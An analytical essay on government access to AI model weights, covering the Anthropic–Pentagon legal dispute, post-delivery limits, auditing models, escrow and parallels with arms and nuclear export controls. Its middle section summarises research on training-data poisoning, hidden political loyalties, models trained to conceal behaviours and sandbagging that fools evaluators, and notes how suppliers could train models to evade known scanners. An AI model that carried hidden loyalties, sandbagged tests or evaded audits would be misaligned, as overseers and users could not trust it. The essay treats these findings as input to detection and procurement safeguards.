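Katsas addressed the lack of a kill switch by pointing to future versions of Claude. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military has to keep adopting new versions or fall behind. The company could therefore build its limits into a later model without changing the one in use.

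Henderson thought that the surrounding words, such as "sabotage", confined "manipulate" to deceptive and subversive acts. In her view, Congress had not meant the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a widely available summary of the case, gets the dissent backwards and has her agreeing that Anthropic fitted the definition.)

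Katsas is right that each new version carries its developer's choices, but that is true of every developer. OpenAI says it runs and updates the classifiers on its Pentagon service, which should give it a more direct way to block a request than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. By the majority's definitions, OpenAI also "manipulates" its product. The difference is that the Pentagon accepts OpenAI's terms, and whether a buyer likes a developer's terms is a poor test of security risk.

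CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns that the ruling could turn a protection against foreign espionage into a way to coerce contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had left a record of the threats it had in mind.

The D.C. Circuit said that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both courts could be right about their own statutes. But they disagree about why Hegseth acted, even though he made both designations on the same day and gave largely the same reasons. Lin's account fits the public insults and the rushed paperwork better. The majority's account also has some support, because the ultimatum of 24 February was about a contract term, and the Pentagon might have dropped even a supplier that refused it without publicity.

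On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He noted that it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

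### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" in its deal with the Pentagon. Most of the limits it published refer to existing law or Pentagon policy, while Anthropic wanted limits that would also rule out some lawful uses. In a leaked note to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He had a motive to criticize the deal, since Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, but nothing in the clauses OpenAI has published shows that he was wrong.

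The eight companies with agreements to supply the Pentagon's classified networks presumably accepted some version of "any lawful use" too, since Hegseth's strategy has in effect made it a standard clause. The "irrevocable government use rights" in emerging federal procurement rules address a different fear, that a vendor will withdraw its model. A supplier that accepted both terms could not restrict the government's lawful uses or lawfully end them.

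Other suppliers have also seen how much money a refusal can cost. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if fully enforced, could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about being associated with it. A smaller developer might not survive similar measures, and could reasonably decide to leave use limits out of its terms.

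### Which limits survive a handover?

Suppose an agency has readable weights on a closed network and wants to analyse the movements of a million citizens. The developer opposes this use. The table compares ways someone could try to prevent it.

| Limit | Effect on the closed network | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Forbids the analysis but does not stop it | The agency, by breaking its promise |
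| Trained refusal | May stop some requests, if the model recognises them | The agency, by fine-tuning |
| Classifier on the agency's computers | May block requests while it is running | The agency, by switching it off |
| Lock on the database | Stops anyone without a warrant number from opening the records | Whoever controls the database |

A trained refusal works poorly in this case because the model, like a classifier, has no way to verify whose records it is reading or what authority the analyst has. A model trained to refuse in unclear cases will also refuse lawful work. Refusals work better for requests that are dangerous whoever makes them, such as one for a nerve agent recipe.

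If the weights were encrypted instead, the developer could end the surveillance by withholding the key, but that would also stop every other use of the model, including any that lives depend on. Michael feared this power, but Anthropic did not have it. A developer that wants its limits to apply after delivery has to keep some control that the government can't remove, and a military is unlikely to accept that from a private company.

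The lock on the database is more promising because it doesn't depend on the developer or the model. A weapon can have a similar lock, so that it fires only after a named officer has approved the target. The government could still remove either lock. But if another body, such as a court or an inspector general, controls the lock, the people who want to break the limit have to persuade someone who doesn't work for them. The developer should make such locks a condition of the sale before delivering the model.

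Contract terms can restrain a government even when the developer cannot see how its model is used, though they look weak in this comparison. The Pentagon fought for months to remove two terms that it could have broken without Anthropic's knowledge, presumably because officials expected their own lawyers to hold them to the contract. This works only if a government's lawyers can stop officials from breaking the terms, so the protection is much weaker when the buyer is a state with weak courts.

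A developer should disclose any limit it trains into a government's model. It can list the refusals in the contract, say which ones it will remove on request, and supply example prompts that trigger them. The agency can then test for the refusals before it relies on the model. An officer who discovers an undisclosed refusal during an operation would have good reason to distrust the developer, even if the developer had meant the refusal only for public users.

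## How a government can check a model it did not build

If a developer declares what its model will refuse, an agency can test for those limits. Undeclared limits are harder to find. The Pentagon's fear that Claude has them is poorly supported, but any recipient of a model would have trouble ruling them out. Nobody can read a model's weights the way an engineer reads a bridge's drawings to work out what load it will bear, because the weights are billions of numbers and no particular number stands for a rule such as "refuse this request". A government learns what a model does mainly by testing it, and it can test only a tiny share of the possible inputs.

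A model may behave normally until its input contains a certain phrase, then do something quite different. Researchers call this a backdoor, and the phrase its trigger. Testers will not find the trigger by guessing, because a trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10²⁵ possible forms, and trying them all at a billion a second would take over 300 million years. A model may also favour someone other than its user, such as the government of the country it comes from, without any trigger.

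### How little it takes to plant a trigger

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much poisoned data it takes to create a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The attack counted as successful if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

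A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough to poison models of every size tested, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made large models very hard to poison.

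Gibberish is only a nuisance, but the team also used a trigger to make a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Frontier models have far more than 13 billion parameters and go through a lot of later training. The later training may help a little, since further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the team's backdoors. But according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Anthropic researchers found that a range of safety training methods failed to remove a backdoor.

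Someone who can put 250 pages on the web might therefore poison a model without its developer knowing, so a developer's sincere promise that it planted nothing does not rule out a backdoor. Even on a closed network, the trigger could arrive as hidden text in an adversary's documents.

### Searching for a hidden loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, to be loyal to a particular politician, then tried to detect that loyalty. If a user held extreme views that would help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, for example through sabotage or political violence. With everyone else, it behaved like an ordinary assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 1% of those where another politician stood to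 gain.

They then tried five standard techniques, such as direct questioning and making the model continue a confession already started for it. Without the politician's name, none of them found anything, even when the questioner knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. With the name, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts. Without the name, an automated auditing agent also could not reliably tell the loyal models from normal ones.

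A ministry should test for the loyalties it has reason to suspect, such as loyalty to the developer or its home government. These tests take little effort, but they may miss a loyalty the model has, and they are of little use for finding one that nobody thought of.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with hidden behaviours, drawn from a set of 14. One was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess, which made up most of the difficulty of the test. An AI agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using conversation alone, and in 58% with the best extra tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to complete.

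The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing it. On these, the agent's average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool helped much. A ministry can't know whether the model it receives is an easy case or a hard one. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model would probably do better. In some failures, the agent had the right clue but drew the wrong conclusion.

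Human auditors, too, have struggled to detect models that deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. A sandbagging model could pass the dangerous-capability tests that a ministry runs after fine-tuning while keeping the capability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute exercise in which one team prepared five models, two of them sandbaggers. The team also gave models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to pick out the sandbaggers.

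After 160 person-hours, the second team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too. So a government may be able to remove hidden underperformance without being able to prove that it was there. To remove it without relying on others, the government needs the power to modify the model.

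### Scanning the weights

A government that can read a model's weights can also use scanners to look for backdoors. Microsoft's scanner relies on two weaknesses of backdoors. First, poisoned models tend to repeat their poisoned training text when prompted with the special markers that normally frame a chat. Second, part of a trigger, the phrase that activates the backdoor, often works as well as the whole, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase among 10²⁵ possibilities. The scanner searches the repeated text for strings that dominate the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable.

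*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors had a fixed response, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. That clean sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works less well when the response varies, as it would if a backdoor made the model loyal to a politician.

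*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. The researchers train a public model, which they assume is clean, to copy the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour, but not what the suspect does near the trigger, because the training prompts do not include the trigger. The researchers then run both models on a wide range of new prompts and look for those on which the models differ most.

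They tried this on eight models with backdoors, using 518 groups of prompts. They rated, from 0 to 1, how well the ten highest-ranked groups matched the hidden behaviour. The method scored between 0.30 and 0.74, compared with about 0.02 for a random order. This gives an investigator good leads but not proof. The researchers had included a few groups because they were close to the triggers, so a ministry whose prompts missed the subject would get less help. The method also scored well above chance at finding political censorship in Qwen2.5, where the researchers had planted nothing.

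Two scanners from November 2026 are further from practical use. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a method that recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors it was tested on. But the tests used two very small models, and the method became less reliable when the attacker trained the model to evade it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that identified all three backdoored models in a test but also marked all five clean ones "suspicious", so a buyer could not have used it to clear any model.

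A clean scan is useful evidence that a model has no hidden trigger, particularly one planted by an outsider. It is weaker evidence against a trigger planted by a supplier who knows which scanner the government uses and can train the model to pass. Governments should use several scanners and keep secret which ones they use.

A backdoor may be easier to detect when it activates than beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which simple detectors, trained on a model's internal activity, almost perfectly separated responses that were about to go wrong from normal ones. The researchers didn't need to know the trigger to build these detectors. An agency could run one alongside its other monitors, although the distracting habits in the sandbagging exercise caused similar detectors to raise false alarms.

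### Eight helicopters in storage

If testing a finished product can't show whether it is safe, the buyer needs evidence from the people who made it. Britain's defence ministry ordered eight Chinook Mk3 helicopters from Boeing in 1995 for special forces. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence Chinook Mk3 helicopters* records that they arrived in 2001 and went into storage because of concerns about their airworthiness.

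The usual explanation is that the ministry's purchase did not include the software access it needed to prove the aircraft safe. Christian Today's *MoD blamed for Chinook 'cock-up'* also attributes the grounding to software problems, while the audit office's summary mentions only airworthiness. In 2004 the auditors found that the £259 million fleet could fly only in clear weather and above 500 feet, according to Public Finance's *MoD bought helicopters that can barely fly* (2004). They expected the helicopters to enter service by 2007, nine years late, at a further cost of £127 million.

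The ministry worked slowly on a technical solution called Fix to Field. In March 2007, when it urgently needed helicopters in Afghanistan, it cancelled that project and decided to convert the aircraft to the existing Mk2 standard instead, which would make them less capable but ready two years sooner. The National Audit Office put the total cost at about £422 million. It thought that faster progress on Fix to Field would have made the conversion unnecessary, so the ministry's slow work as well as the missing evidence contributed to the trouble.

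A ministry that cannot determine what is in a new model may have to use an older one that it understands. It would be worse for the ministry to use the new model anyway, which is more likely if it has to meet a 30-day deployment target.

### What the developer would have to deliver

To check a model properly, a government needs more than the materials for repeating the developer's tests. The table lists what to ask for and what objections to expect.

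| Material | What it helps the government check | Why the developer would resist |
|---|---|---|
| Training records, including data sources, filters and fine-tuning data | Poisoned documents, undeclared limits, planted loyalties | They contain trade secrets and could become evidence in copyright lawsuits |
| Full test results, including failures | Whether the tests cover the government's intended uses | Bad results could embarrass the company or help an attacker |
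| Known flaws, with working attacks | Whether the government's own safeguards stop them | A leak would endanger every other customer |
| Earlier versions of the weights | What each stage of training changed | They reveal training methods, and some may lack refusals |
| Time with the staff who trained the model | What an odd result means | These people are scarce and may lack security clearances |

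The training records are probably the most valuable. Lamerton and Roger found their planted loyalty much more easily in the data than in the model. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random training conversations for signs of trouble. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven that received the worst rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the worst rating was. These are small numbers, but finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation.

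Sampling would be very unlikely to find 250 poisoned documents in the data for a model's initial training. For the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, a random sample of 100 documents would have had roughly a 1 in 6,000 chance of containing a poisoned one, assuming documents of similar length. Someone would have to run a classifier over the whole collection, probably on the developer's computers. The fine-tuning data is much smaller, and a dishonest employee could plant a loyalty there, so a government should ask for it first. Even a complete search could fail. Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker may be able to craft training data that looks innocent.

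Access to earlier versions of the model would make some scans more effective. The method of Haselhorst and colleagues compares the delivered model with a clean one. A version saved just before the final fine-tuning should resemble the delivered model more closely than any public model does, so the remaining differences would be more informative. The comparison would not expose a backdoor planted before the developer saved that version.

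The developer's objections are serious, and a government that dismisses them will get less information. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) calls the conflict between protecting intellectual property and safety fundamental. It discusses dividing an assurance case (a structured argument that a system is safe) into modules whose details the supplier can hide. The government would see what each module claims, but it would need someone it trusts to inspect the hidden details.

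### Putting the materials in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds the materials and gives them to the customer only if agreed events occur. Businesses use escrow for software they depend on, so they can get the source code if the supplier goes bankrupt. A developer could deposit a model's training records, earlier versions, tests and fine-tuning tools. The contract might require their release if the developer closed, stopped supporting the model or missed a deadline for repairing a serious flaw. Another organisation could then take over the repairs.

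A government that wants to check the model before using it cannot wait for the deposit to be released after a failure, so the contract should also let the third party's experts inspect the deposit on delivery. They could run the government's classifier over the fine-tuning data and report what it flagged, without showing officials the rest. If both sides trusted the experts, this would ease much of the developer's worry about trade secrets.

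The experts would also have to check that the deposit is complete and belongs to the delivered model. Repeating the whole training would cost far too much, but they could repeat the last stage of fine-tuning from the deposited earlier version and see whether the result behaves like the model the government received. Every update would need a new deposit, since the old one would describe a model no longer in use.

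Escrow has limits that a contract can't remove. The files don't include the judgement of the people who trained the model, and the government may lack the computing power to use them. If the third party is in the United States, the US government could forbid it to release the files to a foreign government, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic suggests. The developer or its government may also refuse to let the materials leave the country.

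### Who does the checking now

The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires the same confidence in AI that the ministry buys as in AI that it develops. It also requires documentation of the origin of all training and test data, partly to ensure that no adversary has introduced vulnerabilities. Before the ministry reuses an existing model, the official responsible for the risk must have enough information about the model, including its known errors and weaknesses. If the AI comes from abroad, a Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. Every major organisation in the ministry now has such an officer, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

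Few frontier models could meet these rules if the ministry applied them literally, because developers train on huge amounts of web text whose origins they can't fully trace. The cover note says the rules are in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", and tells staff to plan how to comply where they fall short. The rule closest to the lesson of the Chinooks is one of the weaker ones, because it says that contracts "should" consider access to data and algorithms throughout a product's life, and the document defines "should" as recommended practice. For important models, the ministry ought to make this access compulsory and agree the terms before signing, while the supplier still wants the sale.

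According to the rules, the ministry had no set competency profiles for AI-specific roles when they were published. Where its own staff lack the skills, it must bring in outsiders to supervise and teach them. The UK AI Security Institute is an obvious source of help, since its researchers worked on both the poisoning study and the sandbagging exercise. Anthropic employees also worked on both. The companies that make models evidently have much of the expertise in checking them, so a ministry that is checking Claude should have someone outside Anthropic lead the work.

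In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models, and the Pentagon has its own tests for new versions of Claude. The Pentagon uses prompts that imitate real work. These show whether a model is useful and may reveal an undeclared refusal, but they are unlikely to contain a secret trigger. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes a broader approach for the Pentagon. Officials would make explicit claims about a system and collect evidence for each, from the origin of the training data to cybersecurity test reports, continuing while the system is in use.

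Hiring more testers would not be enough. The sandbagging exercise took 48 person-hours per model. At that rate, checking 32 new models a year would take about 1,500 hours, or roughly one specialist's working year. The Pentagon can afford many times that, but the team in the exercise still misjudged three of its five models. Until the methods improve, an agency should limit what an unverified model can do on its own and have a model from a different supplier check its most important work. A loyalty planted by one developer is unlikely to be in the other's model, though both models could have been trained on the same poisoned web pages.

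## Conditions that follow exported weapons and nuclear technology

A developer that gives a government a copy of its model worries about what the government will do with it. States that export weapons and nuclear technology have had the same worry for decades, and the United States makes its customers accept conditions that continue after delivery. A developer could write many of these conditions into a contract for model weights, but some work only because missiles and uranium are physical objects.

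### What buyers of American weapons promise

A foreign government that receives American weapons agrees to use them only for authorised purposes, to keep them secure and not to pass them on without American consent. If the agreement doesn't specify any purposes, the recipient may use the weapons only for those listed in the Arms Export Control Act, such as internal security and legitimate self-defence. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, examines how well the US government enforces these promises.

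The Pentagon's monitoring programme, Golden Sentry, covers weapons that the US government itself sells or gives away. Before delivery, the recipient must give assurances about use, protection and onward transfer, according to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Golden Sentry End Use Monitoring*. US embassy staff then make routine checks at least once a quarter, usually in the course of other work. In one case, an official noticed markings on some vehicles that suggested the recipient had given them to an unauthorised unit.

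Some weapons, such as Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and portable night-vision devices, need enhanced monitoring because they contain sensitive technology, are easy to divert or would cause serious harm in the wrong hands. Embassy staff inspect the storage sites every year and check each item's serial number. One official told GAO that he always looks at the seals on missile containers and examines the missile for tampering if a seal is broken.

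The State Department runs a separate programme, Blue Lantern, for weapons that companies sell directly to foreign buyers. Its officials can check a buyer before granting the export licence, before shipment and after delivery. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that just under a third of the cases closed in fiscal year 2025 ended unfavourably. The rate for all exports is presumably lower, since officials have reason to pick suspicious exports to check. A developer that sells a model to a foreign ministry is in much the same position as these companies, and it could most easily copy the check before the licence.

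### What happens when a buyer breaks a promise

If the president or Congress finds that a recipient has substantially violated its agreement, the recipient becomes ineligible for further American weapons until the president determines that the violation has stopped and receives assurances that it won't happen again. The president can allow some sales and deliveries to continue by certifying that stopping them would seriously harm US security, unless Congress passes a joint resolution finding a substantial violation.

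The process rarely gets that far. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the State Department reported three violations to Congress and judged none of them substantial. Over roughly the same period, the Pentagon recorded 158 possible violations in its tracker. For 76 of these, the tracker had no information on the status or findings of the State Department's investigation.

In 2022 the State Department learned that an adversary had obtained an anti-tank missile. The tracker listed the missile's serial number, but the responsible official told GAO that he had not investigated. Another official couldn't remember a 2020 report that a terrorist organisation had received an American military vehicle, though the case was still open. GAO also selected 12 incidents involving 12 countries and found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those countries during the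 investigations.

Many other incidents were probably trivial, such as a storage door with the wrong lock. The department also paused security assistance to one country after an unauthorised transfer. But a penalty that could end an arms relationship discourages people from reporting violations. A defence official told GAO that embassy staff might not report poorly secured night-vision devices for fear of upsetting the recipient. Smaller penalties that a supplier is willing to use would probably deter more violations.

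Monitoring is weakest on the recipient's promise about use, which is the promise that matters most for AI. GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon's checks were not designed to detect use for unauthorised purposes. An inspector can confirm that every rifle is in its rack without learning how soldiers have used them. Officials learned of 12 of the possible violations in the tracker from the news or social media, much as Microsoft learned of the Israeli military's surveillance from *The Guardian*. In another case, the agreement had not clearly defined the limits on an aircraft's use, so the State Department concluded that the recipient had not misused it.

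### Counting missiles during a war

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) examined about $1.7 billion worth of weapons provided to Ukraine that required enhanced monitoring. As of 2 June 2023, inventories were overdue for just over $1 billion worth of these weapons, or 59%.

An overdue inventory doesn't mean that a weapon is missing, and the inspector general did not examine whether anyone had diverted weapons. The inspector general attributed the delays to practical problems. The Pentagon had too few staff at the supply hubs, it restricted their movements inside Ukraine, and their database was unreliable. The rules required a first inventory within 90 days of a weapon's arrival, but no procedure existed for this kind of monitoring in a war zone until December 2022.

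The new procedure let Ukrainian forces carry out inventories themselves and report the results. Between February and June 2023, the share of overdue inventories fell by 27 percentage points. The Intercept (2025) reports that later reviews found marked improvement as the United States added staff and expanded the checks. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026) reports that by June 2026 Ukraine had received 8 of the 21 types of weapon that require enhanced monitoring, and that the US European Command said the Pentagon had found no credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse.

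This is a good result for a country at war, but it depends heavily on Ukraine's honesty. American staff can't travel to the front, where soldiers fire, lose and abandon weapons, so Ukraine reports its own losses. Weapons that Russian forces capture don't count as diversion. Ukraine has an unusually strong reason to cooperate because it needs more deliveries.

Records can lapse even when the recipient is close to the supplier. In Israel, the Pentagon had records for 69% of the items under enhanced monitoring before the war in Gaza and only 44% in November 2024, according to Defense News (2025). The Pentagon's inspector general blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions there too. Governments at war would probably be the most eager to have a powerful model and the least willing to spare people to help foreign inspectors check how they used it.

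### A launcher that could not fire the longer-range missile

The United States used a technical limit as well as Ukraine's promises to control how Ukraine used American weapons. In December 2022, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Pentagon had altered the HIMARS rocket launchers it sent to Ukraine so that they could not fire ATACMS, a missile with a range of up to 300 kilometres. The rockets Ukraine received reach about 70 kilometres. American officials feared that Ukraine might break its promise not to hit Russian territory with American weapons, according to The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can't Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles*.

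The United States was also refusing to supply ATACMS at the time, so the alteration was a second barrier in case Ukraine got the missiles from one of the eight other countries that had them. Those countries would have needed American permission to pass them on, but the alteration would have worked even if both Ukraine and the supplier had broken their promises.

Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data is like withholding the missile, and training the model to refuse is like altering the launcher. A recipient with readable weights can get around both, as the experiments on filtered models showed. Reversing the changes to the launcher might have been much harder for Ukraine, but nobody outside the two governments knows. The Pentagon would not comment on what it had changed, and The War Zone could only suggest possibilities such as a reduced version of the software. This secrecy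 seems inconsistent with the Pentagon's later complaint that Anthropic might hide limits in Claude.

The United States later changed its policy and sent Ukraine ATACMS, but it kept some control over their use. Reuters' *Pentagon quietly blocks Ukraine's use of US missiles against Russia, report says* describes an August 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that the Pentagon had been quietly blocking ATACMS strikes inside Russia, which Reuters could not immediately confirm. *Pentagon Blocks Ukraine Strikes*, from the podcast Arms Control Wonk, adds that the Pentagon's review also covered other weapons that need American targeting data. These included Storm Shadow, a missile developed by Britain and France, so the United States could also block strikes with its allies' weapons.

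An AI supplier could get similar control by keeping something the model needs, such as a database that the supplier updates every day. The podcast's advice to America's allies was to build their own targeting capabilities, and governments that buy AI would have the same incentive to replace whatever the supplier kept.

### Conditions on nuclear exports

Nuclear exports have stricter conditions. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, the United States can export reactors, their critical parts or their fuel only to countries with which it has a nuclear cooperation agreement, known as a 123 agreement. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) explains the nine criteria that an agreement with a country without nuclear weapons must meet, unless the president grants an exemption.

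The recipient must accept safeguards, which are inspections and other checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, carries them out. They must cover all the country's peaceful nuclear activities, including those unrelated to the United States. Safeguards on whatever the United States supplied must be permanent. The recipient also promises to keep what it receives physically secure and not to use it for a nuclear explosive or any other military purpose.

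The recipient needs American consent to transfer material to another country, enrich uranium, reprocess used fuel, or store American-supplied plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that splits easily, and can produce fuel for a reactor or, if taken much further, for a bomb. Reprocessing separates plutonium from the used fuel.

If the recipient explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand back its material and equipment, and any plutonium the recipient made with them. A plant built with sensitive American technology comes under the same conditions as the technology, and so do the plant's products. A contract for model weights would need a similar rule to cover fine-tuned versions of the model and models trained on its answers. Otherwise a ministry could fine-tune the model slightly and argue that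 the conditions applied only to the original.

Consent rights restrain a recipient only if the supplier is willing to refuse. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 123 agreement and a separate safeguards agreement, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes as the foundation of a multibillion-dollar partnership. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the deal would allow Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel. The United Arab Emirates gave up both when it signed a similar agreement in 2009.

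The Arms Control Association (2026), in an issue brief urging senators to reject the deal, objects that the safeguards agreement strengthens inspection only at sites where the two countries work together. Inspectors would have no assured access to undeclared sites, or to research sites without nuclear material, where a country might develop enrichment machines. The association is a committed opponent of the deal, and key documents remain classified, but this objection seems right because a country that wanted to cheat would be unlikely to do so at a site it shares with the United States.

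Congress can block an ordinary 123 agreement only by passing a resolution that becomes law, so opponents generally need enough votes to override a presidential veto. On 1 December, the sponsors of a resolution to block the Saudi agreement expected the Senate to vote within days (Zengerle, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026). Two days later, AGSI still expected the agreement to enter into force that month (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

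### India's explosion in 1974

Much of the present system developed after a recipient exploited a vague promise. On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s. The United States had supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India had promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

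Both suppliers had told India before the test that they did not accept this interpretation. But the original agreements did not define "peaceful" in a way that clearly excluded an explosion, and neither the IAEA nor the suppliers had inspectors at the reactor. India separated the plutonium in its own plant, and the suppliers had not secured a right to take it away.

Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation with India within days of India's 1974 nuclear test and ended it in 1976. India lost future Canadian help but kept the CIRUS reactor, the heavy water and the knowledge it had gained, and it did not shut the reactor permanently until 2010. The United States kept supplying fuel for an Indian power station for several years after the test.

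In 1978 Congress tightened the rules with a law that, as Kerr and Nikitin explain, required countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities before they could conclude an agreement with the United States. The law also provided for a halt to exports if a country tested a nuclear device. Agreements now rule out any nuclear explosive device, even if the country calls the explosion peaceful.

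The penalty did not last. The United States came to want India as a partner, though India still had nuclear weapons. In 2006 Congress exempted cooperation with India from some of the requirements, and in 2008 the two countries concluded a 123 agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, notes that the United States also persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common export rules, to make a similar exception. A later arrangement gave India the right to reprocess material covered by American conditions.

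A developer that allows "defensive" or "lawful" use of its model risks the same kind of dispute over wording. It would do better to name the acts it forbids, such as letting the model select a person to kill without a human decision. Precise terms would have only partly solved the problem in India's case, because someone must also be able to check whether the recipient is keeping to them.

### How weights differ from missiles and uranium

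If a recipient sells ten missiles, ten serial numbers will be missing at the next complete inventory, unless someone reports false losses. An inventory wouldn't reveal that an army had copied a file of model weights, because the army would still have the original.

Nuclear inspectors use the same principle with weighing and chemical analysis instead of serial numbers. They calculate how much material is unaccounted for:

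*missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50, ships 40 and ends with 108. It should have 110, so 2 kilograms are unaccounted for, which may be theft or measurement error. If a larger plant handles a tonne of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, its books could be wrong by 10 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. A theft much larger than the measurement error should still show up in the books.

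The calculation always balances for weights. If a ministry starts the year with one copy, receives none, officially ships none and ends with one, it has 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0 copies missing, even if a technician has made fifty more. Better measurement can't fix this, because copying weights leaves the original in place.

Exact copying does help inspectors detect tampering. They can compute a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents, and compare it with the developer's. If anyone has changed even one of the billions of numbers in the weights, the hashes will almost certainly differ. This is a better test than a seal on a missile container. But it checks only the file that the ministry shows the inspectors, so they also need evidence that the ministry's system is running that file and not a fine-tuned copy.

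Use also leaves evidence on physical goods. A fired missile is gone, and the mix of isotopes in used reactor fuel indicates roughly how long the fuel was in the reactor. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so any evidence of use has to come from outside them, such as from the operator's logs or the computers' electricity consumption and wear. An operator can delete the logs, and electricity bills show only that the computers were busy, not what the model was doing.

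If the logs survive, they can reveal far more about purpose than a weapon could. An analyst's logged questions might show that he was tracking journalists, whereas a rifle has no record of its targets. Promises about use could therefore be easier to enforce for AI than for arms, provided that the recipient can't secretly alter the logs and someone independent reads them. Governments will resist these safeguards for the same reasons they resist any outside monitoring of secret work.

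Weapons suppliers also have leverage over recipients because weapons wear out and need repair. Ukrainian forces can do much of their own maintenance, but they lack the spare parts, tools and training for some major repairs, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve. Between April and June 2026, American and partner support returned 108 of their weapons and other systems to full working order, including 11 HIMARS launchers and 7 Patriot air-defence systems. F-35 owners depend on similar support, as does Britain for its American-made Trident missiles.

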